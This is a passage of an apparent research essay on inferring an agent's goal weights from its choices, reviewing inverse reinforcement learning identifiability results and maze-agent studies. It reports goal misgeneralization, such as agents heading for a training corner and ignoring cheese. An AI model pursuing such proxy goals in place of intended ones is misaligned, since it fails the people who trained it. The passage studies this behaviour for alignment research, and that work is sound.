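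Suppose an agent has K goals, the experimenter has listed all of them, and value is linear. Let φ_A be the list of amounts that option A provides, one for each goal, and let w be the list of goal weights. The value of A is w·φ_A, which means multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results. At an indifference point between options A and B,

w·(φ_A - φ_B) = 0.

Each indifference point gives one such equation. K - 1 independent equations fix all the weights, apart from their common scale.

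With coins, gems and keys, K is 3, so two equations are enough. If the agent is indifferent between three coins and a gem, and between two gems and a key, then

3w_coin - w_gem = 0 and 2w_gem - w_key = 0.

If a coin has a weight of 1, then a gem has a weight of 3 and a key 6. Weights of -1, -3 and -6 also solve the equations, but an agent with those weights would choose one coin over a gem. The choices an agent makes on either side of the switch point therefore show whether its weights are positive or negative.

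Equations are independent if none of them follows from the others. An indifference point between six coins and two gems gives an equation that follows from the first one above, so it adds no information. If every gem comes with a key and neither ever appears alone, the sweeps can reveal only the sum of their weights. Training levels often have this problem. For example, the coin may always be at the exit.

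Nearly dependent equations can also turn small measurement errors into large errors in the weights. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 90 coins and a bundle of 10 gems and 10 keys, and between 96 coins and a bundle of 10 gems and 11 keys. These equations give the correct weights, 3 coins for a gem and 6 for a key. But if the experimenter records the second switch point as 97 coins, the key's weight rises to 7 and the gem's falls to 2. Comparing ten gems directly with coins is much safer, since an error of one coin changes the gem's weight by only 0.1.

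### A goal missing from the list

These equations are wrong if the list leaves out an attraction. In the earlier example, the gem was in a favoured corridor, and that attraction was worth one coin. The correct equation is therefore 3 = w_gem + 1, so the gem's true weight is 2.

The error also affects the key's estimated weight. If the experimenter placed both gems in that corridor when comparing them with a key, the key's true weight is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, not 6. The original two equations can't reveal this error, because K - 1 equations of this kind always have a solution. A third sweep, comparing coins with a key, would expose it because the switch would occur at five coins instead of six.

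Extra sweeps don't help if something else the agent values comes with every gem. Suppose each gem lies on its own red tile, and the agent values a red tile as much as a coin. If a gem on its tile is worth three coins, and a key is worth two such gems, then all three sweeps agree on weights of 1 for coins, 3 for gems and 6 for keys. These weights predict the agent's choices correctly until someone puts a gem on a plain floor, where it is worth only two coins.

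An experimenter can solve this problem by treating the tile as a fourth goal and finding a third independent equation. If the agent is indifferent between two coins on a red tile and three coins on a plain floor, the tile is worth one coin. The same method can test any suspected attraction.

### When the reward function is unknown

An observer who doesn't want to rely on a list of goals can try to infer a reward for every action in every square of the maze. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred reward function may differ from the reward that developers used in training.

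*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the main obstacle, which it called degeneracy. Even an optimal agent's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. In a less trivial case, an agent that always takes a gem over a coin at the same distance might value the gem 1% more or a thousand times more.

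Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This method gives a definite answer, but it doesn't measure an exchange rate. For the agent that always takes the gem, it sets the rewards for gem and coin as far apart as the limits on reward allow.

Even indifference points, which supply equations instead of inequalities, leave some ambiguity when any square can carry a reward. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each square and changes the reward for moving from square s to square s′ by

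γΦ(s′) - Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which behaviour is optimal. Take an agent that doesn't discount and gets 3 for reaching a gem and 1 for reaching a coin. Give the square next to the gem a potential of 2 and every other square a potential of 0. The agent now gets 2 for stepping onto that square and only 1 for the final step to the gem. If it turns back, it loses the 2 again. Each complete route has the same total as before, so the agent behaves identically, but the gem's own reward has fallen from three times the coin's to the same as the coin's.

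A list of goals rules out this reward function, because a reward for standing next to the gem would be an unlisted goal. The known-goals method therefore gets its unique answer partly from the assumption that empty squares have no reward of their own.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in a group gives the same answer. In the shaping example, the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of whether the agent will fetch the gem or the coin, since the route totals are still 3 and 1, but it does affect the ratio of the reward on the gem's square to the reward on the coin's square.

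More generally, shaping preserves the differences between route totals. On any route that ends the run, the potentials of the intermediate squares cancel, so shaping only subtracts the starting square's potential from the total. If that potential is 1, the totals fall from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0. The gem route is still worth 2 more than the coin route, but the ratio of the totals is now undefined.

Skalse and colleagues also describe a transformation for environments with chance events, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but preserves each action's expected reward. Suppose a door leads to a gem half the time and to a coin otherwise. Rewards of 3 for the gem and 1 for the coin give the door an expected reward of 2, and so do rewards of 4 and 0. If the door is the only way to reach either object, an observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether it values a gem at three coins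 or doesn't value coins at all.

### Learning more from a second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how much an observer could learn from an agent whose choices are noisy in a known way. Their agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which is called entropy regularization. It takes every action with nonzero probability, and the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their long-run values divided by a noise scale, λ. An action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

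Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities isn't enough. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any value v(s) to each square and still find exactly one reward function that fits:

f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in square s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next square. A maze with ten squares and four actions has 40 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each square add up to 1, so only three per square are independent, or 30 in total. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each square.

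A choice depends on both immediate and later rewards, so its log-odds alone don't determine how much each contributes. Suppose an agent goes left or right, collects the reward one step later, and then stops. With λ = 1, the log-odds of going left are the immediate advantage of left plus γ times its later advantage. If γ is 0.9 and the log-odds are 1.3, the immediate and later advantages could be 0.4 and 1, or 1.3 and 0, or many other pairs. Suppose a second agent has the same reward function but a γ of 0.5, and its log-odds are 0.9. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.4 × later advantage = 0.4, so the later advantage is 1 and the immediate advantage is 0.4.

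Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, at most one reward function fits both, up to a constant added to every reward. The exact condition requires, in effect, that the agents' actions vary enough in where they lead. If all the actions in each square led to the same next square, changing the discount factor would not help identify the rewards, because no choice would affect the future.

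For a trained AI system, changing the maze is more practical than changing the discount factor. A second agent trained with a different γ may also have learned different goals, which would break the assumption that both agents share a reward function. But changing the maze helps only if the agent understands the change. If a door now leads somewhere new and the agent acts as if it still led to the old place, the observer will attribute the mistake to the agent's rewards.

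One environment can be enough if the agent has a deadline. As time runs out, the agent plans over fewer steps, which helps an observer separate immediate reward from future prospects, much as a second discount factor would. The deadline adds no such information if the agent ignores it. Suppose the outcome of each move is certain, the agent can wait in its starting square, and it can reach every square within d steps. Suppose also that the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the value of each final position. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent's behaviour in runs of d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant.

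One environment can also be enough if we assume that reward depends only on the agent's current square, but this depends on the layout. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move takes the agent to a neighbouring square and runs never end, the agent alternates between black and white whatever it does. Adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one doesn't change its behaviour, because the discounted loss on the next white square cancels each gain on black. If the coin is on black and the gem on white, the observer can't compare their rewards. The ambiguity disappears if bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, because the agent can then choose whether to change colour.

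### What the constant does to an exchange rate

Adding a constant to every reward, like adding a constant to every utility, changes the utility-level ratio but not the marginal rate of substitution or the compensating quantity. If the rewards for occupying a gem square, a coin square and an empty square are 3, 1 and 0, adding 1 to all of them lowers the gem-to-coin ratio from 3 to 2. Subtracting the empty square's reward from the other two restores the ratio to 3.

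Adding a constant to the reward at each step leaves the compensating quantity the same only if the constant continues after the agent has collected its object. If an analyst adds 1 to each step but nothing after the run ends, a ten-step trip gains six more points than a four-step trip, and the predicted choice may change. So if reward is known to be zero after a run ends, the analyst can't freely add a constant and has to estimate the actual reward or penalty per step.

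Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows λ. An observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the scale of the rewards either, but exchange rates don't depend on that scale. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown in 2016 that an observer who watches an optimal agent in suitably chosen environments can recover, up to a scale and a constant, a reward that depends only on the agent's position.

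### When the discount factor is unknown

The results for two discount factors assume that the observer knows both. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, point out that with the wrong values, either no reward function fits both agents or a single one fits but may be false. In the left-or-right example, suppose the observer believes that the second agent's γ is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Solving the equations then gives a later advantage of 2 and an immediate advantage of -0.5. These values reproduce both agents' choices exactly, but the immediate advantage has the wrong sign. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two agents, usually only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit all the agents.

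With one agent and no further assumptions, every discount factor can fit the agent's choices. Economists established this for dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options while looking ahead. John Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone don't identify the discount factor in these models. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that for any discount factor below 1, some set of payoffs explains the choices perfectly, and that those payoffs are unique once the analyst sets the payoff of one reference option, often to zero. Many researchers therefore assume a discount factor, such as 0.95.

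The usual alternative is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some change affects an agent's future payoffs but not its immediate one. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the example of a petrol station's reward scheme. A customer's points don't affect the immediate benefit of filling the tank, but they affect how soon the customer gets a prize. If customers buy more often as they approach the prize, the increase is evidence of how much they value the future. Another example is an American prescription insurance scheme under which patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their annual spending reached $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. Patients who look ahead start cutting back before they reach $2,510, while those who ignore the future cut back only after they pass it.

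Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, once values very close to 1 are excluded. This set may contain more than one value, although many economists had assumed that the restriction determines a single one. In one of their examples, with two options and three possible states, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. An agent's small response to a change in the future could mean that it cares little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. The size of that difference also depends on the discount factor, because it includes payoffs further ahead.

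Moving a gem can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a gem d steps away adds 3γ^d to the log-odds of taking its route, and moving it from 6 steps to 10 lowers the log-odds by 0.41. Then

3(γ^6 - γ^10) = 0.41,

which has two solutions, about 0.95 and 0.77. At 0.95, the agent still places considerable value on the gem at both distances. At 0.77, it values the gem so little at 6 steps that it has little left to lose. A third distance distinguishes them. Moving the gem from 2 steps to 6 should lower the log-odds by about 0.5 if γ is 0.95, but by about 1.2 if γ is 0.77.

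Moving the gem satisfies the exclusion restriction only if it leaves the immediate payoff of the agent's next step unchanged. A per-step cost does not violate this, because the next step costs the same wherever the gem is. But the restriction fails if the move puts a turn at the start of the route, brings the agent past another object, or changes how attractive the route looks. If half of the 0.41 drop came from the gem looking smaller, only 0.205 would reflect discounting, and the solutions would be about 0.98 and 0.66. The experimenter can check for this by keeping the agent's view the same and lengthening the route behind a corner, as long as the agent knows the route is longer.

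Abbring and Daljord prove that choices determine a single discount factor if two conditions hold. First, taking the reference option next leads to the same distribution of future states whatever the agent does now. Second, the change also affects the future in a way that would matter to a very short-sighted agent. Decisions about when to stop meet the first condition, because stopping leads to the same end from anywhere. A maze agent that can leave through an exit at any time is therefore easier to study than one that has to keep going. The analyst still has to know the value of leaving, at least up to a constant.

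Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction that also gives a single discount factor. For the example with solutions at 0.34 and 0.95, it gives 0.31. But it requires the difference in value between two complete sequences of choices to be the same in two situations. Abbring and Daljord argue that this is hard to justify in practice, because the difference includes the future payoffs that the analyst is trying to infer.

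### Present bias and the shape of payoffs

An agent with present bias gives extra weight to whatever it can have immediately. The most common model multiplies a reward t steps away by βδ^t, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β further discounts everything that isn't immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; appeared online in 2025) extends the earlier results to this model. It assumes that the agent correctly foresees its own future bias, in which case two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite set of pairs of β and δ.

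Limited data may still not separate β from δ. A β of 0.8 with a δ of 0.95 gives the next step a weight of 0.76, and so does a β of 0.95 with a δ of 0.8. Abbring and colleagues found that they could estimate the product precisely but each factor only poorly. They suggest looking instead for preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's future options. An experimenter could, for example, give a maze agent an early chance to lock the door to a nearby coin. If the agent locks it and walks on to a distant gem, it may be guarding against choosing the coin later.

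Economists can also narrow down the discount factor with assumptions about how payoffs vary. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) considers assumptions such as "a higher price never lowers a seller's payoff" or "each extra unit adds less than the last". Assumptions that set payoffs equal, or in a fixed proportion, can reduce the possible discount factors to a few values, while inequalities usually leave a range. Neither kind requires the analyst to set one option's payoff to zero, a step that can distort predictions about new situations.

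Hao and colleagues applied the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For a group that planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, they assumed that payoffs rise with market profitability. This assumption put the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, below the range of 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume. Such a range can still be too wide to give a useful exchange rate. If a maze agent had a per-step discount factor in this range and were indifferent between object A and an object B eight steps nearer, A would be worth 3.7 to 21.6 times as much as B.

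For AI systems, "more coins are never worse" is a natural assumption of this kind, and an experimenter can test it at equal distances before relying on it. It would fail for an agent that wants exactly three coins to open a door and avoids carrying more.

All these methods must assume the right form of discounting. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 reverses its preference. Buying a gym membership has a reward of -1, exercising -16, the benefits afterwards 30 and going home 0. At the start, buying and exercising is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, but once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1. If it reconsiders at each step, it will buy the membership and then go home.

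An observer who assumed exponential discounting would conclude that the agent likes buying memberships, when it actually dislikes buying them. Knowing that the agent discounts hyperbolically doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generated by non-exponential discounting generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the behaviour that is optimal for it.

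### Separating goals from planning

The gym example raises a more general problem, because the observer has to know how the agent plans before inferring what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their short proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

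Suppose an agent prefers a gem to coins until it is offered three coins. It may weight gems at 3 and coins at 1 and plan correctly. It may have a gem weight of 6 and a planner that overlooks half of each gem's value. Or it may have weights of -3 and -1 and a planner that always picks the worst option. In the last case the ratio of the weights is still 3, but the agent would be better off without gems or coins.

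Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Varying the maze can help an observer who knows the planner tell reward functions apart, but an agent that overlooks half of each gem's value can do so in every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that together explain the behaviour can also generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour. Some useless explanations are almost that simple. One pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that just reproduces the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the agent takes and 0 to the rest, with a planner that always maximizes immediate reward. A realistic account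 of the agent's goals and mistakes contains more information, so it will usually be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants gems or wants to avoid them.

Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The proof that any reward function fits some planner doesn't depend on this informal part.

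Researchers who infer preferences in practice respond by adding assumptions about the planner. The most common is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better options more often, according to a formula such as the logistic model. This rules out the planner that always picks the worst option, but it misleads when errors are systematic, since an agent that repeatedly makes the same mistake will appear to want the result. Owain Evans and colleagues instead allowed for specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann review other approaches, including learning the planner from examples, assuming it is close to noisily rational, and treating apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited computation. They accept that methods that add such assumptions can perform well on well-specified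 problems, but object that behaviour alone can't justify the assumptions.

Experimenters usually have more evidence about an AI system's planner than about a person's. They can offer a single object at various distances to see how far ahead the agent can navigate, tell it the value of an outcome and test whether it uses that information, or examine its internal computations. These tests make some planners much less plausible, but applying the results to the main sweep assumes that the agent plans the same way there.

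The ambiguity matters little for predicting the agent as it is now. An agent with a gem weight of 3 and an agent with a gem weight of 6 that overlooks half of a gem's value both switch at three coins. Their behavior may diverge if the planner improves, for example because developers give the system more time to think. The first agent would still switch at three coins, but the second might give up as many as six. An exchange rate measured in a weaker system therefore applies to a stronger one only if the weaker system's choices already reflected its goals accurately.

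### What each set of assumptions recovers

| Assumptions | What the choices determine |
|---|---|
| All K goals listed, linear value, K - 1 independent indifference points | Every goal weight, up to a common scale |
| The same, but an unlisted attraction accompanies every gem | The sum of the gem's weight and the attraction's |
| Unknown rewards, optimal agent, one environment | A large set of reward functions, including a constant one |
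| Unknown rewards, entropy-regularized agent, known discount factor and noise scale, one environment | One reward function for each way of assigning values to the squares |
| The same agent model and shared rewards, with two known discount factors or two sufficiently different environments | The reward function, up to a constant |
| Unknown discount factor, no restriction on payoffs | Nothing about the discount factor |
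| One informative exclusion restriction, reference payoff known up to a constant | A finite set of discount factors, apart from values very close to 1 |
| The same, where taking the reference option next erases the effect of the current choice | One discount factor |
| Present bias that the agent foresees, two suitable exclusion restrictions | Usually a finite set of pairs of β and δ, with their product easiest to estimate |
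| Payoffs that rise with a known quantity | Often a range of discount factors |
| Unknown planner | Nothing about the reward function |

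## Evidence from agents trained in mazes

One maze-solving network has been studied closely enough to test whether its choices give an exchange rate between its goals. This line of experiments began with a simpler game.

### From a moved coin to a moved cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect coins in a video game called CoinRun. When they moved the coins, the agent ran past them to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, they let it pass through the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, so "go right" predicts its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

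The coin may still have attracted the agent somewhat. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignores coins would touch one by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implies. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it.

They also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the agent ran through the wall. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the critic's estimates reflect the goal weights behind an agent's choices.

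In a second game, the agent is a mouse that searches randomly generated mazes for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a top-right region, whose size they varied. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese in new places more often, but they still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large. Agents trained with medium-sized regions sometimes choose the cheese and sometimes the corner, which makes them good candidates for measuring an exchange rate.

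### Choices at the decision square

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network was tested in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares with the cheese anywhere. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the decision square is where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. If the cheese lies on the way to that corner, there is no decision square and the mouse doesn't have to choose.

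The researchers ran the network in 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would have that accuracy. A logistic regression on three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | -1.405 | 75.9% |
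| Decision square to cheese, in steps | -0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | -0.516 | 81.7% |

The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows, and the cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In an online comment, monte m mapped the success rate by the cheese's position, using 10,000 mazes with a decision square. The mouse always found cheese inside the training region. Its success rate fell, though not linearly, as the cheese moved away from the corner. The map shows a correlation, and some of its 5 × 5 blocks contain few mazes (35 in one case).

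### Trying to extract a rate

The regression's intercept is 1.355, so we can calculate where it predicts a 50% chance of reaching the cheese. But Mini and colleagues don't state the units of the distances. The coefficients make sense if each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average, which gives a 79% chance in an average maze. The units can't be squares, because cheese outside the training region is at least five squares from the corner, and the formula would then give the mouse at most a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

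On that reading, if the cheese is at an average distance from the corner, the prediction falls to 50% when the cheese is about 1.24 standard deviations farther than average from the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther than average from the corner, the prediction is just below 50% at average distances from the decision square. The estimated switch point therefore depends heavily on where the cheese is in the maze, as well as on how far the mouse has to walk.

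Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients. Steps and straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. In a smaller regression on about 550 mazes, the same network had coefficients of -0.348 for steps and -0.745 for straight-line distance, which reverses their order of importance. Calculating an exchange rate requires the effect of an extra step, which can't be estimated reliably from these data.

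The regression also omits the distance to the corner. If the mouse is trading the cheese against the corner, moving the corner farther away should make it choose the cheese more often. The evidence on this is mixed. On its own, the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". But an earlier regression, which Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gave this distance a positive coefficient, which is consistent with a trade-off. They had expected a negative coefficient and suspected a statistical artefact, but one reader replied that a positive one was natural if a longer walk makes either destination less appealing.

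Noise is a further problem. The network samples each move from its calculated probabilities, so it can choose the cheese at the decision square and still not reach it. Suppose it always sets off towards the cheese but has a 5% chance of leaving the route for good at each later junction. It then reaches the cheese in 77% of runs with five such junctions and in 60% with ten. Anyone fitting a regression to these results would mistake the errors for a reluctance to walk.

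Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, avoided this problem by looking at the probability of the first move towards the cheese. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. The mouse reliably became less likely to set off towards the cheese, so path length does affect the choice itself. We can't infer the size of the effect from the training discount factor of 0.999, because a trained agent may not discount at that rate.

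Finally, reaching the cheese ends the run but reaching the corner doesn't, so a mouse that goes to the corner first can still fetch the cheese later. In some mazes the mouse also settles short of the corner, so "the corner" may be only a rough description of what attracts it.

### Are "cheese" and "corner" the right goals?

Turner and colleagues reject the idea that this network's goals are a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right". In one of their two example mazes, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour, so no fixed number of steps per cheese fits both choices.

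Grietzer and Turner add that if an agent has a fixed value for each goal, discounted over time, its choices should depend on the number of steps and not on straight-line distance. But their evidence for an effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is weak. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, omitting this distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks, including the original, trained with regions of different sizes. The coefficient was zero for three networks and positive for one.

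The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much harder to dismiss, because its coefficient was negative in all 13 networks. Planning ahead doesn't explain it either. A mouse that wants both the cheese and the corner has more reason to take the cheese first when it is far from the corner, because it would be harder to fetch afterward. The network is instead less likely to go to the cheese as that distance grows.

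Grietzer and Turner suggest that a more complicated set of goals might explain this. The mouse could gain some value on every turn, more when it is closer to the corner, and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would also have to discount the future and not know that the cheese ends the run. Fetching distant cheese would then mean spending many turns far from the corner. They doubt that such a model would predict the network's choices well, but think it is worth testing.

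An exchange rate can still be useful without describing how the network works inside, as long as it predicts choices over a stated range of mazes. The two detours suggest that the mouse will go at least four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but fewer than two for cheese farther away. Separate rates for different parts of the maze could capture this. The approach would fail if each rate predicted choices only in the mazes used to measure it. The regression gives some reason for optimism, since it uses three distances and makes 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

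### Editing the network's view of the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it computes 128 grids of numbers called channels, and 11 of these have high values at the cheese's location. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is evidence that the cheese's location drives the choice, rather than a feature that happens to accompany it.

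Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places farther from the route to the corner. The dependence on position therefore appears even when there is no cheese and the researchers choose the target.

These edits don't directly measure a goal weight. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's internal values with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled the weight on cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek the cheese more often. A better explanation is that subtracting the vector usually stops the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it does little because the network already detects it. An experimenter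 could use the edit as a control, to check what the mouse does when it can't detect the cheese, but not to adjust how much it values cheese.

### Differences between agents trained alike

A rate measured in one network may not apply to another trained in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 runs where the line didn't block the way, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Its choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

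In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 agents in simpler 5 × 5 mazes. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial values and the training mazes. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem.

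The explanation is that computers store yellow as a combination of the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that uses the green channel will tend to go for a green line, and one that uses the red channel will tend to go for the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. These agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and this preference explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over a red line. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

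Accidents make the choice percentages harder to interpret. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. If accidents are equally common in both directions, a 50% split still marks the indifference point, but in a distance sweep they may be more common in one direction. Suppose an agent hits the near object in 20% of the runs where it is heading for the far one, and hits the far object in 5% of the runs where it is heading for the near one. An even split then means that the agent was heading for the far object in 60% of all runs. Mazes with a decision square avoid this problem because neither object lies on the route to the other.

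### Agents that choose among many objects

Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. For each agent, they fitted a score to each object so that the difference between two scores predicted the log-odds of choosing one object over the other. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A single scale can therefore describe an agent's preferences among many objects fairly well, even though its training never required it to compare the objects.

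These scores don't yet give an exchange rate in steps, because the objects were in random places and each score averages over many distances. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring in 75% of runs, the difference in log-odds is 1.1. Two extra steps to the cross might cancel this preference, or it might take twenty. Recording the distances in each run and adding them to the model would help to estimate the number.

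The training reward doesn't establish an agent's exchange rate between objects either. The agents earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each other step, so an object was worth ten steps. But each training maze contained only one rewarded object, so the agents never had to choose between two. The order of training also affected the result. When two successive goal objects shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

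Langosco and colleagues' "keys and chests" game shows another way a second goal can arise. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A sweep could measure how far it would walk for a key it didn't need.

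### A sweep for the cheese and the corner

To measure the rate in the cheese maze, an experimenter could build mazes that each have one decision square, with the cheese down one branch and the top-right corner down the other. The experimenter should also include each maze's reflection across the diagonal from the start to that corner. Reflection swaps "up" and "right" but leaves the start and the corner in place, so averaging the two versions removes any bias towards one direction.

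The experimenter then changes one distance at a time. Adding bends to the cheese branch lengthens the path without moving the cheese. On a grid, the length of a path between two fixed squares can change only by an even number of steps, which limits the precision of each switch point. In a separate series, the experimenter moves the cheese and adjusts the bends to keep the number of steps constant. This separates the effect of path length from the effect of the cheese's position.

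The most important test is to lengthen the path to the corner. Suppose the mouse switches away from the cheese when the cheese is 18 steps from the decision square and the corner is 12 steps from it. If the corner is moved to 22 steps away, a mouse that trades the cheese against the corner should switch later, at 28 steps if it discounts exponentially or has a fixed penalty per step. A mouse that takes any cheese within 18 steps would still switch at 18, and would have no exchange rate between the cheese and the corner.

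This network has no memory, so the experimenter can calculate its exact probability of each move at the decision square without repeated runs. The experimenter still has to test different layouts, because the arrangement of walls may affect the choice. Each layout also needs two baselines. Removing the cheese shows how often the mouse takes the cheese's branch anyway, and blocking the way to the corner shows whether the mouse can reliably reach the cheese at that distance. The experimenter should repeat both baselines whenever a path changes, since a new bend may itself attract or deter the mouse.

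Varying the amount of cheese would require a new agent, because this one trained with a single piece per maze. Some of the new training mazes should offer a choice between rooms with different amounts, or training will do little to teach the agent the difference. Suppose the new agent will take up to seven extra steps to get two pieces instead of one, and is indifferent between one piece at 18 steps and the corner at 12. If two pieces are worth twice as much as one and the agent discounts exponentially, one piece is worth about 1.8 visits to the corner.

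The experimenter should fit the rate on some layouts and use it to predict choices in others, including layouts with new distances to the corner. The predictions should be more accurate than both the three-distance regression and a constant guess. Repeating the sweep with the cheese in several parts of the maze would show where a single rate stops predicting the agent's choices, and using several training seeds would show how much the rate varies between agents.

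Agents trained differently could provide a further check. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that seek out mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent ignores the cheese, these methods should favour mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The resulting agents were more likely to pursue the cheese than agents trained on a fixed mix of mazes, although some still favoured the corner. In a valid sweep, the agents that learned to pursue the cheese should show a higher value for it, relative to the corner.

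None of these studies ran such a sweep. Grietzer and Turner came closest with their hand-edited mazes, but they didn't vary the amount of cheese or report the path length at which the mouse became indifferent.

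## Exchange rates from utilities fitted to language models' choices

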